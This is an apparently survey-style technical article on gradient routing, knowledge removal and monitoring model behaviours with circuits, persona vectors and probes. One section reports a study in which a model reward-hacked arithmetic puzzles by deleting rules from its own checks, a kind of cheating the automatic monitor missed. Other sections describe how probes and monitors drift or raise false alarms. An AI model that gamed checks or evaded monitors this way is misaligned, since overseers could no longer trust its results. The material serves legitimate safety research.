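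If the fixed weights are much larger than the trained ones, the neurons hardly change during training. This keeps their roles consistent but restricts what they can learn, because the network has to work with nearly random features. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in this state can't approximate certain functions well.

Freezing weights works less well in transformers. In a small vision transformer, freezing some weights at zero left the barrier almost unchanged. Freezing them at non-zero values raised the accuracy of the network halfway between two trained networks, but it stayed well below that of the trained networks themselves, and larger frozen values made training difficult. Bürgin and colleagues suggest that freezing scattered entries may not distinguish whole attention heads from one another. They did not test whether individual heads kept their roles.

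Since F is random, nobody can know which neuron will have which role until they have trained and examined one network. The labels from that run should then apply to later runs with the same F and D. Choosing a neuron's role would also require setting the weights close to those the role needs, as Fittschen and colleagues did when they wrote induction circuits by hand.

### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) use the training data to choose which parts of a network learn from each example. As the gradient is computed backwards from the loss through the layers, their method multiplies it by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that depends on the example. Training on an example can therefore change only part of the network, even though the whole network is used to produce the output.

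Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one of the numbers in the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number included "California", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted the gradient for those three. Adding a constant to this one number made the model write about California.

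They also tried to remove knowledge of viruses from a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion initially worsened predictions on both. They then trained the model briefly on general text, followed by two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on hazardous biology, but only 0.03 above it on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement hardly changed the biology figure (0.17), so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

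### One step of selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some heads and neurons in every layer for the knowledge to be removed, and it masks the gradients of the weights themselves, so that labelled examples can't change any other part of the network. There are three cases:

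- If an example is labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, training computes all the gradients but changes only the removable weights.
- If an example is labelled as ordinary, the removable weights are set to zero while the network processes it, and training changes only the other weights.
- If an example has no label, training proceeds normally and can change every weight.

Take a model with one removable weight of 0.10 and one other weight of 0.20, whose output is their sum. The target is 1, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. One step gives:

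| Example | Output | Other weight afterwards | Removable weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| labelled as unwanted | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| labelled as ordinary | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| unlabelled | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

After training, the developer sets the removable weight to zero for good.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained models on data without the biology articles, or without those articles and everything on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

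They expressed each result as the share of the usual training compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A low figure for biology means successful removal, and high figures elsewhere mean that the model kept its other abilities:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Filtering out biology | 5% | 93% | 110% |
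| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 4% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because they were trained on more general text with the saved compute. Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the broader filter, but much less than the narrow one.

The masked model was also slow to relearn biology. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. This took 350 steps for both the masked model and the one trained with the broader filter, and 325 for the one trained with the narrow filter. It took only 50 for a model that had first learned biology and then undergone RMU, a standard method for suppressing knowledge after training.

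These models are small, and the experiments measured loss, not what someone could do with their help. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a related method, which gives each category of sensitive knowledge its own removable neurons, works in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. Anthropic, which collaborated on that work, calls the results preliminary and says it has not applied the method to its production models.

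### When the labels miss some examples

Gradient routing is most useful when some relevant examples are unlabelled, because a filter misses those examples and they train the whole model as usual. If every relevant example had a label, filtering would be simpler than gradient routing.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted material the rest of the network still learns with masking. They trained a 64-million-weight model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on English plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled,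 and it was smaller in larger models across the tested range of 8 to 64 million weights.

The unlabelled stories in this test were a random sample, so they closely resembled the labelled ones, but real detectors tend to miss particular kinds of example. Ward, Hu and colleagues studied such a case in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), using reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, where it had to return both a solution and the code to check it. An automatic monitor detected cheating when the model replaced the check with one that always passes, but never when the model deleted one of the puzzle's rules from the check.

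When Ward and colleagues lowered the score for detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the check and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. In their routed version, they left the score unchanged and added two sets of neurons to every layer, one of which could be removed later. Training on answers with detected cheating changed only the removable set, while training on all other answers changed both. They also switched off the removable set while training the model on coding problems that offered no way to cheat. The full model replaced the check in up to 38% of its answers, but after they deleted the removable neurons, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. The share of puzzles the remaining model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

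They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the model before fine-tuning and about 80% for a model with the same added neurons but no routing. This experiment used one training run per method. Without such a prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and routing had no clear advantage.

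Routing often lowered performance on the intended task compared with other methods. Useful skills may form partly in the removable neurons and be lost when those neurons are removed. In some settings, the model also started cheating in every answer during training, which left no honest answers to learn from.

### Whether unlabelled examples settle in the chosen region

Cloud and colleagues attribute these results to what they call absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region. These features also help the network predict related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

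In the two-weight example, if labelled examples have already raised the removable weight to 0.70, an unlabelled example has an error of only 0.10, so the other weight rises by 0.01 instead of 0.07. Each weight still receives half of the update, but the update is a seventh as large, so the unlabelled example hardly changes either the chosen region or the rest of the network.

Ward and colleagues call the smaller update "inoculation" and use "absorption" only if a larger share of the update goes to the removable part. They also point out that in reinforcement learning, a model that already earns a high score from detected cheating gains little by finding other kinds. This happened with the 8-billion-weight model, where undetected kinds of cheating never emerged in training, so there was nothing to absorb. This lack of exploration can't explain the fine-tuning results, because the recorded sessions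 already contained the unlabelled cheating.

There is good evidence that the chosen region must help process the unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues tried an alternative that used one set of neurons for labelled examples and another for all other examples. Deleting the first set removed the knowledge only when every relevant example had a label. When the sets are separate, features learned from labelled examples can't reduce the error on unlabelled ones.

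The evidence that the chosen region receives a larger share of the update is weaker. Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in their bilingual model with all masks switched off. The removable weights received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, as absorption would predict. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so Spanish text was still changing them. Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small experiments and found no strong separation. They call their evidence for absorption weak. However, routing worked better than first training the removable part on labelled cheating and then freezing it, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed part isn't the whole explanation.

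Deleting the region can't settle the question either, because the model would also lack the knowledge afterwards if it had never learned it. In the Wikipedia experiment, even before the deletion, the model did only about as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, with more removable neurons and some weights that all examples could change. That model did about as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute before the deletion, and 12% after it. This drop is much better evidence that the model had learned biology and that the chosen region was essential to it.

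### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What someone needs before training | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric network | an earlier run with the same fixed weights, to see which neuron does what | often the neuron, in small image classifiers |
| Hand-written circuit | a full account of how the circuit works | the individual heads |
| Gradient routing | labelled examples, or a detector that recognises some of them | a group of units |

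Gradient routing doesn't determine what each unit within the group will do. The same rule applies to all 64 reserved neurons in a layer, so they remain interchangeable, and the starting weights and data order still determine what each one learns. Examples also pass through the rest of the network, so a routed behaviour can depend on features that formed elsewhere.

Routing can't be set up for a behaviour nobody foresaw, because nobody can label examples of it. Related examples may help, as they did when a monitor recognised only one kind of cheating, but Ward and colleagues warn that the method fails if what the removable neurons learn from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones. An asymmetric network doesn't require anyone to name the behaviour beforehand, but someone still has to notice it in one run and trace it to a neuron before they can predict its position in the next.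 A model with a different architecture needs new fixed weights and a new first run.

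## Monitoring a behaviour when its location may change

Gradient routing gives developers a known group of units to watch, but only for behaviours they can label in advance. For anything else, they have to choose something to measure that will still be informative after more training. There are three main candidates:

| Target | What the monitor records | What to measure again after further training |
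|---|---|---|
| Fixed units | the activity of heads or neurons that someone identified earlier | whether removing them still changes the behaviour, and whether other units now matter more |
| A direction in the residual stream | how far the model's activity lies along it | whether it still separates examples with and without the behaviour, and what level is normal |
| Outward behaviour | the share of answers that show it | the same share on the same prompts, in this model and in a control |

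Monitoring outward behaviour is the only method that doesn't depend on how the model produces the behaviour. But it can only detect what the model already does, so an earlier warning has to come from monitoring the network's internals.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A list of the units that carry out a behaviour can go out of date during training, as it did when subject-verb agreement moved from one attention head to another in Pythia-1B. Even in a finished model, the list may be only one of several that explain the behaviour equally well.

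In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They treated it as a network of about 32,500 connections, each carrying the output of one head or neuron layer to a later one. They searched for a small set of connections that could do indirect-object identification with all the others set to zero. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

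The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

The circuits differ more in their connections than in their units. One uses 68% of the model's units (its heads and neuron layers) and the other uses 73%. Their overlap is 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes. So the experiment doesn't show that two separate groups of heads can each do the task.

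The second circuit isn't an independent backup either. Deleting the first circuit's connections from the full model lowers accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remain. Someone who had found only one of these circuits could reasonably have called it "the" circuit, because it can do the task alone and the model fails without it.

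Testing components one at a time can also make important ones seem unimportant. Chen, Jin and colleagues found three connections, all on one path through a single late head, that reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%.

It is therefore safer to say that a unit belongs to one set that can produce the behaviour than to call it the responsible unit. A different list at a later checkpoint may come from the search rather than from a change in the model. Even without the penalty, two searches of the same GPT-2 model with different seeds gave lists that overlapped by only 18.5%. A researcher can check for this by running the search more than once at each checkpoint and testing whether lists from different checkpoints differ more than lists from the same one.

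Defining the behaviour more strictly reduces the ambiguity. With another search method, the lowest overlap between runs was 6% when a circuit only had to favour the right name, and 34% when it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Heads growing apart during training

Instead of choosing units to watch, one can measure every head throughout training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* does this with a number that describes how precisely a head's weights must be set. Hold all the other weights fixed and allow the loss to rise by at most ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that stay within this limit. For very small ε, the coefficient is

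λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

It is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted rise in loss is halved. Three examples with two weights show how it behaves:

| Rise in loss | Volume left when ε is halved | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 50% | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 71% | 0.5 |
| w₁⁴ (w₂ has no effect) | 84% | 0.25 |

A head has too many weights to compute this volume directly, so the researchers nudge the weights at random around their current values and multiply the average rise in loss by a constant.

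Researchers tracked a measure of each of the 16 heads in a two-layer model over 50,000 training steps. The heads' curves began alike and then separated. Grouping the curves by shape gave nearly the same groups as examining what each head did at the end of training. In the second layer, heads that had memorized many common phrases finished with high values, while induction heads finished with low ones. The model's two induction heads had almost equal values on general text but differed on computer code, and one of them turned out to be more involved in predicting repeated punctuation and symbols.

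This is good evidence that the measure detects heads becoming different from one another, but not that it can predict a head's later role, because the groups came from curves covering the whole run. At step 8,500, the heads that would become previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict simple phrases. At the same step, one first-layer head that later helped match brackets was completing words such as "transactions".

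Groups fitted to one run carried over, with some errors, to three runs with new starting weights, so a forecast might be possible. One could test this by grouping heads using only the first 5,000 steps of each curve, then predicting the heads' final roles in new runs. The estimated values may be inaccurate, because the theory behind them assumes that the weights have reached a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. The researchers have more confidence in the ranking of heads than in the exact values.

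### Persona vectors

Many heads and neurons add to the residual stream, so a direction in it could persist while the units that contribute to it change. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy or "evil", meaning an intent to harm or manipulate people. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method:

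1. Write one prompt that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both prompts.
3. Use another model to score the answers, and keep those that are coherent and clearly show the intended character.
4. At one layer, subtract the average residual-stream vector of the answers without the trait from the average of those with it, as for the misalignment directions in fine-tuned models.

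To monitor fine-tuning, one measures how far the model's average activity has moved along this direction, in units of the original standard deviation. If the average was 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it is now 2.4, the shift is 0.8 standard deviations.

Researchers have linked such shifts to behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarizes the original work as showing that the vectors predict the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracks a related "toxic persona" feature, which rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. The feature also followed the misalignment scores when further training realigned the model. However, we can't tell from a link between shift and trait how often a shift would be a false alarm.

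### How long a direction remains usable

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights, after only 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model's activity still strengthened the corresponding traits, even though their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity near zero. But in Apertus, another open model, "evil" vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

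An old vector that can still steer a model may be poor at detecting the trait. Steering needs only some overlap with the trait's current direction, but detection can fail despite that overlap if unrelated variation along the old vector hides the trait.

Linear probes classify an input from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned successors. The direction separating harmful from safe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random safe one, never fell by more than 0.015.

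In models that were still training, however, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The information was still present, and mapping the new activity back to the old restored the probes in all nine cases. Fitting that mapping requires running the same inputs through both checkpoints, but no new labels. Tsatsos's models had finished pretraining, which may explain why their directions remained usable for longer.

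How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its type. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict benchmark performance. One type, trained on Apertus at step 400,000, still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. The AUC of another type, tested on OLMo-3, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

### False alarms

A probe may also respond to something other than the behaviour it is meant to detect. Tsatsos found that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. On that second set of prompts, their AUC was only 0.03 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's, so they were partly detecting alarming wording.

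Persona vectors work better for some traits than others. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), an "impolite" direction separated contemptuous answers from others with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. The "sycophantic" direction had an AUC of only 0.57 at distinguishing answers that pushed back against the user from those that did not.

The measured size of a shift also depends on which model processes the answers. The same study measured one fine-tuned model along the Assistant Axis, a direction associated with a chat model's usual character. The shift was −0.06 standard deviations when the original model processed both sets of answers, but about −0.63 when the fine-tuned model processed its own. The first method detects changes in the text, and the second also detects changes in how the model represents text, so an alarm threshold set with one method would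 be wrong for the other.

### Outward behaviour needs a control as well

Tests of outward behaviour avoid the problem of moving units and rotating directions, but a single score may not show which behaviour changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, with about 400 test items for each.

With 400 items, a measured rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Two checkpoints would have to differ by roughly 3 points before the change could be distinguished from sampling noise. A behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand would not appear at all in about two out of three such tests.

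Behaviour can also drift for reasons unrelated to the suspect data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on data from a teacher with no animal preference, their probabilities of naming particular animals still rose, fell or briefly spiked. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.87 across 60 cases in the number-sequence experiments. An alarm threshold should therefore be based on control runs with neutral data and should differ between traits.

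Developers can monitor all three targets, each at a different interval. *What Broke & Why* recommends checking a model's drift on neutral prompts every 25 to 50 steps of reinforcement learning, and its internal activity at each checkpoint. It suggests checking attention patterns only at selected checkpoints, and calls them a "causal clue, not proof".

### A test for early warnings

Suppose someone claims that an early checkpoint reveals which heads will later carry a behaviour. The following test would check the claim:

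1. At the early checkpoint, record the chosen heads and the rule that selected them, using nothing from later in training.
2. Finish training, then remove those heads together by replacing their outputs with averages. Measure how much the behaviour weakens.
3. Do the same with many random sets containing the same number of heads from each layer.
4. Do the same with a set chosen from the finished model, to show how much effect a well-informed choice can have.

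The result can be expressed as

score = (drop for early set − average drop for random sets) / (drop for final set − average drop for random sets)

If accuracy falls by 30 points without the early set, 4 without a random set and 35 without the final set, the score is (30 − 4)/(35 − 4) = 26/31, or 84%. A score of zero means the rule did no better than choosing heads at random from the right layers. Comparing effects is fairer than comparing lists of heads, because the early set may differ from the final set and still be as important.

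Using more random sets makes the rule less likely to pass by luck. If the rule picked heads no better than chance, removing the early set would still do more damage than removing any of five random sets one time in six. With 99 random sets, this would happen only one time in a hundred. Removing the early set should also leave unrelated abilities mostly intact, since heads that support all text prediction would pass the test for almost any behaviour.

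A weak effect doesn't prove that the early set of heads is unimportant, because other parts of the model may be able to do the same job. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from a contrasting prompt, as Yao and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement, would show whether those heads carry the relevant information. The whole test also has to be repeated in new training runs, because using many random sets in one model still tests the forecasting rule only once.

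These steps test whether the rule finds the right heads, but a warning also predicts that the behaviour will appear. Testing that prediction requires including runs in which the behaviour never appears. Suppose it appears in 10 of 200 runs, and the rule gives a warning in 8 of those 10 and in 10% of the other 190. Then 19 of the 27 warnings are false.
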